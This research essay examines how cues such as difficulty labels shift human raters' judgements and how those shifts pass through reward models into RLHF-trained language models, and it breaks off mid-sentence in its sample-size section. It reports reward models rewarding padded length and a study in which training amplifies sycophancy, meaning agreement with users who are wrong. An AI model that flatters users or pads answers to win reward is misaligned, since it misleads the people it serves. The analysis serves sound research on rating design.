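Raters usually work through a batch of items, and each item can affect the rating of the next. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined scores that crowd workers had given to machine translations on a 100-point slider. Translations after a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those after a low-scoring one, an assimilation effect. The effect was strongest in the first third of a batch of 100 and much weaker in the last third, perhaps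 because workers had by then settled on how to use the scale.

Two tasks with only two possible answers showed the opposite pattern. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events came first. When workers who always gave the same answer were excluded, the rest were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given. This could be a contrast effect, or they may have expected the two answers to come up about equally often. The direction of an order effect can therefore depend on the type of judgement.

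Adding more raters reduced the effect on translation scores but did not remove it. All the workers saw a given batch in the same order, and the gap was still 0.12 standard deviations when Mathur and colleagues averaged 15 scores for each translation. Some of that gap may be luck, since a few good translations will happen to follow other good ones in a fixed order. But averaging does not remove an influence that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise argue that the effects of stress average out if they differ at random from rater to rater, but stay in the data if they push most raters in one direction. A prompt-level hint is the same for everyone who sees it, so collecting more ratings would not reduce its effect.

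Order effects could also look like an effect of difficulty. If a project groups its hardest prompts together and many of the answers are poor, each poor answer may lower the rating of the next one. An analyst might then conclude that raters judge answers to hard questions more strictly.

### Whether raters would notice

Raters' own reports of whether a hint influenced them might not be reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose the better AI response in 20 pairs. After four of those choices, they saw the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had chosen, and were asked to explain why they chose it. In 91% of these 200 cases, they raised no objection in their explanation.

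One participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so. Two language models read the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it, so someone who was puzzled but did not want to argue with the website would count as having missed it. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. Some defended the displayed response with points that came from the one they had chosen. Many may also have had no strong preference to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

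The study shows that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, so researchers should compare the ratings of people who saw a difficulty label with those of people who did not, even if the first group say they ignored it. The study does not show that a cue can change a preference, because the swaps came after the choices.

### What a difficulty hint would add

None of these cues indicates that a task was hard. Claims about the AI's ability come closest, because a weak model and a hard question both make a wrong answer more likely. But only a hard question excuses the wrong answer, since someone who thinks a car drives badly has no reason to forgive its mistakes. Studies of beliefs about ability therefore cannot show whether a difficulty hint would raise or lower a rating.

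They are more helpful on the pairwise vote. The crash video could change choices because one clip was riskier than the other, and the two balloon answers also differ in ways that a hint could make more important. Answer B should gain votes if "most experts fail this" makes raters want to see the reasoning, but if the hint makes them focus on whether the final figure is right, Answer A should gain votes, at least from raters who can work out the angle.

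## How a shifted rating passes into a reward model

A difficulty hint can affect a reward model only through the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was or what the rater was trying to judge. A difficulty hint fits that definition. Its effect on training depends on which responses' ratings it shifts and on how developers turn ratings into training data.

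Suppose that, for the balloon question, Answer A deserves a 4 and Answer B a 3. If one rating point equals one unit of reward, A should win 73% of the votes. The shift sizes below are invented, because nobody has measured them for difficulty hints.

### The same shift for both answers

If the line "most experts fail this" raises a rater's opinion of both answers by the same amount b, that amount cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

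(r(A) + b) − (r(B) + b) = r(A) − r(B)

With b = 0.5, the rater values the answers at 4.5 and 3.5, so the gap is still 1 and A still wins 73% of the votes. The hint doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them cannot learn anything about the hint.

This works only if both ratings shift by the same amount, and a rating scale can prevent that. An allowance of 1.5 points would raise Answer B from 3 to 4.5, but Answer A could rise only from 4 to 5, the top of the scale. If the developers then compared the two scores, they would find a gap of 0.5 points instead of the true gap of 1.

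The shift does not cancel in pointwise training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the usual squared error for a group of responses to one prompt into two parts. The first depends on how closely the differences between the model's scores match the differences between the ratings. The second is the squared difference between the average score and the average rating. If the hint raises the average rating of the balloon answers from 3.5 to 4, the second part pulls the average score up to 4.

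The reward model can learn to associate the shift with particular prompts only if the prompt's text helps predict whether raters saw the hint. If the line "most experts fail this" raises ratings by half a point and a project prints it only above physics questions, the model can learn to add half a point to its scores for physics answers. If a random half of the raters see the line, whatever the question, the model learns the average shift, a quarter of a point, and adds it to every score.

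### Why the language model may not change

Even when a reward model has learned to add half a point for physics, the language model trained on it may come out the same. Developers usually train the language model to get high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible outcome of this training as

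π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) over all possible answers, and it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Adding b to the reward of every answer multiplies both the numerator and every term in Z(x) by exp(b / λ), so the factor cancels. For example, suppose the starting model gives Answers A and B half the time each, and λ = 1. Without the hint, the trained model gives Answer A with probability 54.6 / (54.6 + 20.1), or 73%. With the hint adding half a point to both rewards, the probability is 90.0 / (90.0 + 33.1), also 73%.

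Real training only approximates this optimum, but the result applies to any amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use the same cancellation in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the prompt's contribution no longer cancels when responses are labelled individually instead of in pairs. Training must then estimate that contribution explicitly. If the estimate leaves out the half point, training will treat every answer to a hinted question as better than expected, including the one that says 78 degrees.

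### Where a shared shift does harm

The extra half point matters when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose they keep only answers that score at least 3.5 as examples for later training. They would keep answer B, which the hint raised from 3 to 3.5, and discard a better answer that scored 3.4 on a question without the hint. If 40% of the prompts carry the hint, the reported average also rises by 0.2, even though the answers are no better.

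Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much prompt-level errors can worsen this kind of selection. They trained three versions of small reward models on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. One version learned each prompt's correct average rating, another learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt. They then used each model to select the top 30% of a pool of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

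With the larger of two model sizes, the responses picked by the correctly trained version had human helpfulness ratings 0.111 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those picked by the version with shuffled averages, and 0.118 points higher than those picked by the version trained only on differences. But the version trained only on differences was the best at choosing between two responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3% for the correctly trained one, so a developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would have chosen the version that picked less helpful responses.

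Shuffling the averages is a much cruder error than adding half a point to some prompts, so a hint would probably do less harm. The effect of worse selection on the final model is also unclear. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned language models on data filtered with and without the prompt-level information and detected no difference between the models.

### A shift for one answer only

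The label "This model reasoned for four minutes" appears beside Answer B alone, so its effect stays in the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − b)))

If two answers are equally good and b = 0.5, the labelled one gets 62% of the votes. For the balloon pair, the same shift lowers Answer A's share from 73% to 62%. A shift of 1 would make the vote even, and a larger one would favour the answer with the upside-down fraction.

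The same shift changes close votes most. If Answer A were better by 3 units instead of 1, its share of the votes would fall only from 95% to 92%.

A prompt-level hint can have the same effect if raters compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons, and that they can improve the data because the answers tend to differ more in quality. But if only one of the two prompts includes the line "most experts fail this", b no longer cancels.

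A reward model can fit votes distorted in this way perfectly well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a vote, which is the quantity that the Bradley–Terry formula equates with the difference in scores, as

log-odds = d + k × (true gap)

The default d is a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to its quality, and k is how strongly the rater responds to the true gap in quality. If each answer has its own fixed bonus, d is the difference between the two bonuses. The Bradley–Terry model can then reproduce the votes exactly by including each answer's bonus in its reward, so a good fit is no evidence that the rewards measure quality alone.

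Xing finds something like this default in an older perception experiment, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For a given difference between the bars, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step of real difference. However, people may also have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose.

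If the label is placed at random, most of its effect cancels out. Suppose half the raters see the label beside Answer B and half see it beside Answer A. Answer A wins 62% of the votes in the first group and 82% in the second, which averages to 72%, one point below the correct figure. Labels about reasoning time are not placed at random, though, because some models reason for longer than others and also write differently.

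### A narrower gap

A hint may also make raters less sure of the difference between two answers without favouring either. After reading "most experts fail this", a rater may stop trusting their own calculation of the angle and choose almost at random. In Xing's formula, k falls:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (r(A) − r(B))))

If k drops from 1 to 0.6, the gap of 1 counts as 0.6 and Answer A's share falls from 73% to about 65%.

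This does little damage if k is the same for every pair. The reward model still ranks all the answers correctly, and developers can offset the smaller gaps by reducing the KL penalty in proportion. However, Xing shows that the information in each vote about a small gap is roughly proportional to the square of k, so at k = 0.6 developers need about 2.8 times as many votes to be equally sure which answer is better.

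If the hint appears only on prompts tagged as hard, the ranking for each prompt is still correct, but the language model learns less from those prompts. With λ = 1 and the two answers equally likely initially, training raises the probability of Answer A to 65% instead of 73%. The hard prompts, where developers most want improvement, would then have the least influence on training.

The ranking itself can be wrong if k differs between pairs for the same prompt. Suppose a third answer, Answer C, deserves a 2 and says that the string leans backward. The table applies one of Xing's examples to the three answers, with 100 votes on each pair.

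| Pair | True gap | k | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88 | 12 |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But when all pairs have the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total votes. Answer B has 128 and Answer A has 120, so the reward model puts B first. Raters could produce this pattern if they can easily tell B from C but a hint makes them doubt any answer as brief as A.

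These values of k differ by a factor of ten, which is a large effect to expect from a one-line hint. But people differ widely in sensitivity even without hints. In the experiment with the bars, the most sensitive participant had a k six times that of the least sensitive.

Xing also tested whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. The votes contained more circular patterns, like A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, than chance would produce (p = 0.008). The misfit was small and could come from combining different people's votes on different prompts, so it is weak evidence of uneven attention.

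The votes alone cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. A 65% share for Answer A could mean that the true gap is 0.6, that the true gap is 1 but raters respond to only 60% of it, or that the true gap is 1 but Answer B gets a bonus of 0.4. All three produce the same expected share, so collecting more votes would not distinguish them.

### Scores given under different hints

Some developers turn pointwise ratings into pairs by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. This is safer when the same rater scored both responses under the same conditions, as in HelpSteer2. In the original HelpSteer, according to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, each response had a single annotator who rated it independently. If a project with that design also used hints, two answers to the same question could have scores from raters who did not see the same hints.

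Suppose someone adds a useful sentence of explanation to Answer A, which makes it better by 0.2 points. One rater scores the improved version with no hint. Another scores the original below the line "most experts fail this" and adds 0.3 points for difficulty. Each score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the improved version wins with probability

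Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores that the improved and original versions would get from many such raters, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this formula in one of their training methods.

Without a hint, the improved version wins with probability Φ(0.2 / 1.41), or 56%. With the hint on the original, the gap becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the probability drops to 47%, so the label is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though neither rater did anything unreasonable.

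If the hint had appeared above the improved version instead, that version would have won 64% of the time. Over many pairs with randomly placed hints, the average is again about 56%. Hints cause harm when their placement follows a pattern. For example, a project might start printing difficulty labels in the same month it starts collecting answers from a new model. Only the new model's answers would then get the extra 0.3 points.

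The probability depends on the noise in the scores as well as the gap between them. If a rater uses a narrower part of the scale, the gap and the noise may shrink by the same proportion, leaving the probability unchanged. A hint changes the probability only if it moves one score relative to the other or shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than the noise.

### How a reward model learns a hint it never sees

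A response-level hint adds b to some ratings, but the reward model must predict those ratings from the text alone. If the hinted responses tend to be longer, giving a higher reward for length reduces the model's errors. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, in which a model attributes the effect of a missing variable to the included variables that correlate with it.

In a linear regression of ratings on length alone, the weight on length settles at

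learned weight = true weight + b × Cov(hint, length) / Var(length)

The hint variable is 1 if the rater saw the hint and 0 otherwise. Cov(hint, length) is the covariance of the hint variable and response length, which is positive if responses rated with a hint tend to be longer. Var(length) is the variance of response length.

Suppose raters see "This model reasoned for four minutes" beside half of the responses and rate those responses 0.5 points higher because of it. The hinted responses average 400 words and the others 200, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each group. Suppose also that length has no effect on quality. Measured in hundreds of words, length has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with the presence of the hint, so the learned weight on length is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125 points per hundred words. An answer padded with 400 extra words would therefore gain half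 a point, as much as the hint added, regardless of how long the model had reasoned.

A reward model is far more complicated than this regression, and training on pairs does not follow the formula exactly, but the effect is in the same direction. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden variable influences both the quality of a response's content and its length, while preferences depend only on content. The learned reward still depended on length, so padding a response raised its score.

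The hint could also lead a reward model to prefer technical vocabulary. Suppose "most experts fail this" appears above physics questions and raises the ratings of their answers, which contain many technical terms. A pointwise reward model should attribute the higher ratings to the question, because the hint is the same for every answer to it. But it may partly attribute them to the terms in the answers. It would then score Answer B higher if B used more of those terms, even though the original hint favoured neither answer.

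Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give some reason to worry about this. They replaced every prompt with the same instruction and rescored the responses. The scores still clustered strongly by original prompt for every model they tested, so the models were responding to features shared by answers to the same question, even when the question was removed.

A hint's effect on ratings is likely to reach the reward model through response length, because reward models already tend to favour longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among those that raters choose, and that length correlates with other features such as confidence and agreement with the user. Not all of this is an error, since people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges.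 A developer therefore cannot tell from the size of a reward model's weight on length how much of it came from a hint.

### Why more data does not help

More ratings reduce only the random error. In the regression above, if each rating has random noise of about one point, the weight on length has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with 1,000 ratings and 0.002 with 100,000. But the estimate approaches 0.125 instead of the true value, zero. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* reports another simulation in which the bias of an ordinary regression stays at about 0.31 at every sample size.

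Adding raters can even make a wrong label more likely. The table shows how often the improved version of Answer A wins when the developers average several ratings of each version.

| Raters per version | Wins with no hint | Wins with the hint on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 67% | 41% |
| 100 | 92% | 24% |

With no hint, averaging reveals the small true difference. With the hint, it reveals the false one.

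*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which training on pairs can make a model rely on an irrelevant feature. The feature may differ on average between winners and losers, as length would if hinted answers were longer and won more often. It may also be correlated with a feature that does matter, such as completeness, and receive some of the weight that feature should get. Both problems depend on the kind of pairs in the dataset, so they can persist even with unlimited data of the same kind. The proof is for a simplified class of language models, in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each answer is.

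Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pairs of responses still ranks them by their true average value if hidden context acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every response, and the noise meets a mild condition. A hint that appears more often beside long responses violates the requirement that the distribution be the same for every response.

They also tested the effect of a strong hidden influence. In one public dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model had no information about which task each rater had. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels. This is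 an extreme case, because telling raters to judge something different is a much larger intervention than telling them a question is hard.

### From the reward model to the language model

Training the language model can turn a small reward for an irrelevant feature into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, the two kinds are equally good, and the reward model scores the long ones 0.5 higher. With λ = 1, the optimal model under KL-regularised training writes long answers 62% of the time. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, it writes them 99% of the time.

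Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same chain for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the learned reward favours agreement on average if the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. If agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs but only 2% in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

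Their experiments cover the later part of the chain. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and decreased on the others.

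The paper did not trace the rewards back to particular raters, so the step from biased votes to biased reward rests on the proof. For a difficulty hint, it is also an assumption that the hint biases the votes at all. If it does, and the reward model ties the bias to length or vocabulary, the bias should pass into the reward in the same way.

Developers might not notice shifted ratings if they check only a reward model's accuracy. Wu, whose participants defended choices they had not made, also trained two reward models on preference data after randomly swapping the labels of some pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33% for the larger model.

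The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but the model trained on them still gave longer responses higher scores. When Wu used that model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, its choices scored no better than random ones under the model trained on the original labels, even though its own scores for them kept rising.

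Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores almost destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A response-level hint would also change close votes most. But Wu reversed all of those votes and a hint would not, so the damage should be smaller.

### The rater-state audit framework

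Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use three formulas to describe the whole route from rater to language model. They suggest that stressful work changes what raters prefer. That is a different cause from difficulty hints, but the formulas apply to anything that pushes votes in one direction.

The first describes the votes. If a fraction f of them come from raters in the altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring one response by δ, the overall chance moves from p₀ to

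p = p₀ + f × δ

In one of their illustrations, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, so an even vote becomes 53% to 47%. A response-level difficulty hint would cause the same shift if its strength were b = 0.5 and a quarter of the raters saw it.

The second formula gives the change in the reward gap when the reward model fits the votes exactly:

Δr = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

For a move from 50% to 53%, Δr is about 0.12. By the third formula, ideal KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(Δr / λ), so the odds rise by 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

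The framework also models raters who work in groups and are affected together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their votes are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the shift of f × δ.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured f, δ or the correlation between raters, and they say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking. The formulas show that a shift could survive training, but they provide no evidence that one exists.

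The planned pilot would not supply that evidence either. It would compare three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training, on 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. It would measure how quickly and strongly each version validates the user's feelings, to find out whether these measures are reliable and can distinguish the versions. Since the versions differ in training data and method, a difference between them would not show that the raters' state caused it. Testing that requires either records of the raters' working conditions, which companies rarely publish, or a controlled experiment.

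Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also identify a weakness in the usual test of a reward model, which measures how well it predicts human votes it was not trained on. If those votes come from the same raters under the same conditions, a model that has learned the bias will predict them better than one that has not. Likewise, if raters saw the difficulty hint "This model reasoned for four minutes" when casting both the training votes and the test votes, a reward model that had learned to favour long answers would score higher on the test.

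## How large the shift could be, and the experiment that would measure it

For now, estimates of how far a difficulty hint moves a rating have to come from similar cues. The blog Replication Index discusses one such cue, the price of the previous car in an auction of 1,477 classic cars. That price moved bids for the next car closer to it, although nobody had asked the bidders to compare the two. The table lists this result alongside effects from psychology, sport and the rating of AI outputs.

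| Cue | Outcome | Size in original units | Standardised size | How it differs from a difficulty hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High against low number (*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*) | Mostly facts and prices | Varies by study | 0.83 | Gives a value on the answer scale |
| Number against no number (Bystranowski and colleagues) | Legal judgements | Varies by study | 0.58 | Gives a value on the answer scale |
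| Price of the previous car (Replication Index) | Price of the next car | Slope of 0.15 | 0.2 | Gives a price, but asks for no comparison |
| Mark at the top of a slider (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf) | Product rating | 3.4% of the interval | About 0.15 | Suggests a rating directly |
| Harder routine (*Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*) | Execution score | Women: 0.14 to 0.20 points out of 10; men: about 0 | Women: slope of 0.195; men: −0.009 | Real difficulty, chosen by the gymnast |
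| Strict against lenient college, same grade (Swift and colleagues) | Admission | 87% against 30% | Not comparable | States the difficulty as a number |
| Good against bad previous item (Mathur and colleagues) | Translation score | Not given in points | 0.18 | Concerns a different item |
| Flattering against unflattering description (Morabito and colleagues) | Opinion of a model | 4.21 against 3.96 out of 5 | 0.43 | Concerns the model's ability |
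| Crash against safe driving (Dandekar and colleagues) | Choice between two clips | Cliff's delta of 0.31 | About 0.56 | Concerns the car's ability |
| Delay of 9 seconds against 2 (Tan and colleagues) | Thoughtfulness | 6.09 against 5.76 out of 7 | About 0.33 | A sign of effort, without words |
| Text appearing at once (Chen and colleagues) | Decisive votes | −25.8 percentage points | 1.14 Bradley–Terry units | Also affects ease of reading |

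### Why these sizes cannot be averaged

Some of these figures compare two opposite cues, and others compare a cue with no cue. The unflattering description of a model may have lowered opinions as much as the flattering one raised them, in which case each description alone accounted for only half the difference.

The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst treats ties and answers that received no vote. In the compar:IA lottery, the penalty for appearing at once was 25.8 points among decisive votes, but 15.9 when Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. Among all the answers in the lottery, most of which received no vote, the share that won fell by only 1.5 points.

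The size of a shift in percentage points also depends on how evenly matched the two answers are. A fall from 50% to 24% of the votes equals a drop of 1.14 in Bradley–Terry score, but the same drop would lower the share of an answer that wins 95% of the votes by only 9 points.

Standardised effects are comparable only if they use the same kind of standard deviation, such as that of single ratings or that of each person's average. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.2. If each person gives 15 ratings, their averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. A hint that adds 0.2 points then has a standardised effect of 0.2 on single ratings and 0.4 on the averages. Dandekar and colleagues analysed each participant's average, which is one reason their figure of 0.56 for the driving videos is probably too high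 for a single judgement. That figure also assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution.

The gymnastics figure is the change in execution score for each standard deviation of difficulty, rather than a difference between groups. Nobody knows how many standard deviations a rater would infer from the word "hard".

### Plausible ranges for three kinds of hint

The ranges below are inferences from this evidence, not measurements, and someone else could reasonably set them wider. Each compares a hint with no hint. The earlier formula for comparing two noisy scores converts ratings into votes. Under that formula, raising one answer's score by 0.2 standard deviations turns an even vote into a 56% to 44% split.

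| Hint | Change in a pointwise rating, in standard deviations | Change in an even vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "This question is hard", above both answers | −0.2 to +0.2 | 0 to 6, in either direction |
| "This model reasoned for four minutes", beside one answer | −0.1 to +0.3 | −3 to +10 for that answer |
| "Most answers here score 2 out of 5", above both answers | −0.6 to −0.1 | Close to 0 |

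The evidence is strongest for the quality anchor. The effect of 0.58 in the legal studies is a reasonable upper limit, since those studies had a control group without an anchor. The lower limit is close to zero because the low mark on the slider did not lower ratings at all. A line about the project's usual scores should have more effect than that mark, which carried no information, because *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found weaker effects for less informative anchors. In the slider experiment, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so the line might shift ratings almost as much on an instruction page as beside the answer.

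"This question is hard" contains no number, describes a different dimension from the one being rated, and doesn't require a comparison. The car auction didn't require a comparison either, but its anchor was a number on the dimension being judged, and the effect was still only 0.2 standard deviations. Anchoring alone should therefore move ratings by less than that. Raters' allowances for difficulty could have a larger effect, as they did among the admissions staff, but the people who judged the weight-guessing contest made hardly any. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would mean that about one rater in five changed a mark by a full point on a five-point scale, which seems a generous upper limit for the effect of one vague sentence.

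The direction of the shift is much less certain for a difficulty hint than for the quality anchor. A rater who sees a 2 on the form should lower a score that would have been a 4, whatever the psychological explanation. The hint "hard" may raise a score because the rater excuses an error, or lower it because the rater expects one. Raters may also respond in opposite ways, and if half add 0.3 points while half subtract 0.3, the average stays the same even though every rating has changed.

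The range for the vote allows for the possibility that the whole shift reaches only one of the two answers.

The best guides to the effort label's effect are the nine-second delay and the panel of supposed thoughts, which raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. But those ratings were of thoughtfulness, understanding and trust, which are closer to effort than a plain quality rating is. The 25.8 points from compar:IA are too high an estimate for a written label, because a label doesn't make an answer easier to read. The range for votes extends a little further than the formula implies because people seem to use effort more when they can compare two amounts of it, as the replications of *The effort heuristic* suggest. The low end is slightly negative because some raters may expect a better answer from four minutes of reasoning than the one they get.

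### The same answers under different hints

An experiment could replace these ranges with measurements. Researchers would choose a few hundred questions with known answers, half hard and half easy, based on how many people get them wrong. They would randomly assign each rater to see "This question is hard", "This question is easy" or no hint, regardless of the questions' actual difficulty. All three groups would see the same answer to each question.

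Two further conditions would show a response-level hint, either "This model reasoned for four minutes" or "This model answered in two seconds". Half the raters in each of the five conditions would score single responses and half would choose between two, making ten groups. In the pairwise groups with a response-level hint, a random draw would decide which answer gets the hint. Raters who score single responses should see only one response to each question, or they will start comparing responses.

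"This question is hard" is a better main hint than "most experts fail this" because the second also tells raters to expect a bad answer. A smaller extra group could see the second hint, to measure how much that expectation adds. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which tests how the layout of a labelling task changes the labels, warns that two designs can reveal sensitivity but cannot estimate its full range. Similarly, one wording of the hint cannot represent every way of telling raters that a question is hard.

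One reason not to save money by using AI judges is that they could respond to a difficulty hint in the opposite direction from human raters. In the same work, presenting two labelling questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6 percentage points but raised the share that language models labelled offensive by 2.7 points.

Random hints will often be false, and raters who notice an absurdly easy question labelled "hard" may stop believing the labels. Short batches of about ten questions would help. Researchers should also tell participants about the false hints afterwards and let them withdraw their data, as Wu did after swapping people's choices. Alternatively, the hint could be "One earlier rater found this question hard", which would be true of almost any question if the pilot group were large enough. But this hint is weaker, so a null result would be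 weaker evidence against an effect.

### Telling leniency from closer scrutiny

If "hard" lowers the average rating, raters may have become harsher, or they may have read more carefully and found real errors. Responses with known correctness can separate the two. Let R be the change in the average rating of correct responses when researchers add the hint, and W the change for wrong ones. Then

change in leniency = (R + W) / 2

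change in the gap = R − W

If the hint raises the correct balloon answer's rating from 4 to 4.1 and lowers the wrong one's from 3 to 2.7, leniency falls by 0.1 but the gap widens by 0.4, so raters have become better at telling the answers apart. If the correct answer instead stays at 4 and the wrong one rises to 3.4, leniency rises by 0.2 and the gap narrows by 0.4, so raters are excusing the error.

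The balloon answers alone would not be enough, because the correct one is also the short one. Each question needs a short and a long version of both the correct and the wrong answer. Otherwise, raters who appear more accurate could simply have started to prefer shorter answers.

Researchers should allow ties and record how long each rating takes, since closer scrutiny should take longer. On compar:IA, ties were 9.8 percentage points less likely, from a base of 36.1%, when one answer appeared at once and the other did not. That cue reduced ties, but a prompt-level hint could increase them by making raters doubt that they can tell which answer is better. An analysis restricted to decisive votes would miss this effect.

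The experiment should also record confidence, but only for a random half of the raters, because asking for it may change how they judge. Reported confidence also depends on the layout. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the average confidence of seven language models in their offensive-language labels fell by 6.6 percentage points when they were given the same tweets six at a time.

The question "How hard was this?" should come after the last rating. The answers show whether raters noticed and believed the hint, but asking earlier would make everyone think about difficulty, including the control group. The driving experiment has a similar weakness. After the video, Dandekar and colleagues asked both groups of viewers which skills the car should learn, to make them think about its abilities, but didn't ask the group without a video. The written answers confirmed that the crash had lowered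 people's opinion of the car, but the question may have strengthened the effect on their later choices.

### What each explanation predicts

The experiment needs one more comparison to separate all the explanations, in which some raters choose between an answer labelled "hard" and an unlabelled answer to a different question. Only one answer has the hint, so the hint can change the choice even if it would shift the ratings of two answers to the same question equally.

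| Explanation | Single answers labelled "hard" | Vote when both answers share "hard" | Choice against an unlabelled answer to another question | Effort label beside one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | Ratings rise, mostly for wrong answers | Moves closer to even | Labelled answer gains | No change, as both answers faced the same task |
| Assimilation to expected failure | Ratings fall | Little change | Labelled answer loses | Depends on the quality the label suggests |
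| Effort inference | Little change unless an answer looks laborious | Longer answer may gain | Little change | Labelled answer gains |
| Neglect | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Scale distortion | All ratings shift together | No change | No change | Ratings may shift, but votes do not |
| Closer scrutiny | Wrong answers fall; correct ones hold or rise | Better answer gains | Correct answers gain; wrong ones lose | Depends on whether the labelled answer is correct |

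Pointwise ratings can distinguish allowance, which raises them, from assimilation, which lowers them, but not assimilation from scale distortion, because both can lower every rating. Asking raters to choose between the labelled answer and an answer to another question can distinguish those two. A rater who thinks less of the labelled answer will choose it less often, while one who has only changed what a 3 means will choose it as often as before.

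Neglect is the hardest explanation to establish, because allowance and assimilation could cancel out in the ratings of wrong answers. But if raters expect failure and also excuse it, their ratings of correct answers should still fall, since a correct answer has nothing to excuse. Under neglect, the hint changes neither set of ratings, even among raters who later remember it.

The experiment includes an "easy" group because any extra line on the screen might make people read more carefully. If the "hard" and "easy" labels change the ratings in the same way, the cause is probably the presence of a label rather than its meaning.

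### How many raters

For two groups of equal size and one rating per rater, the usual formula is

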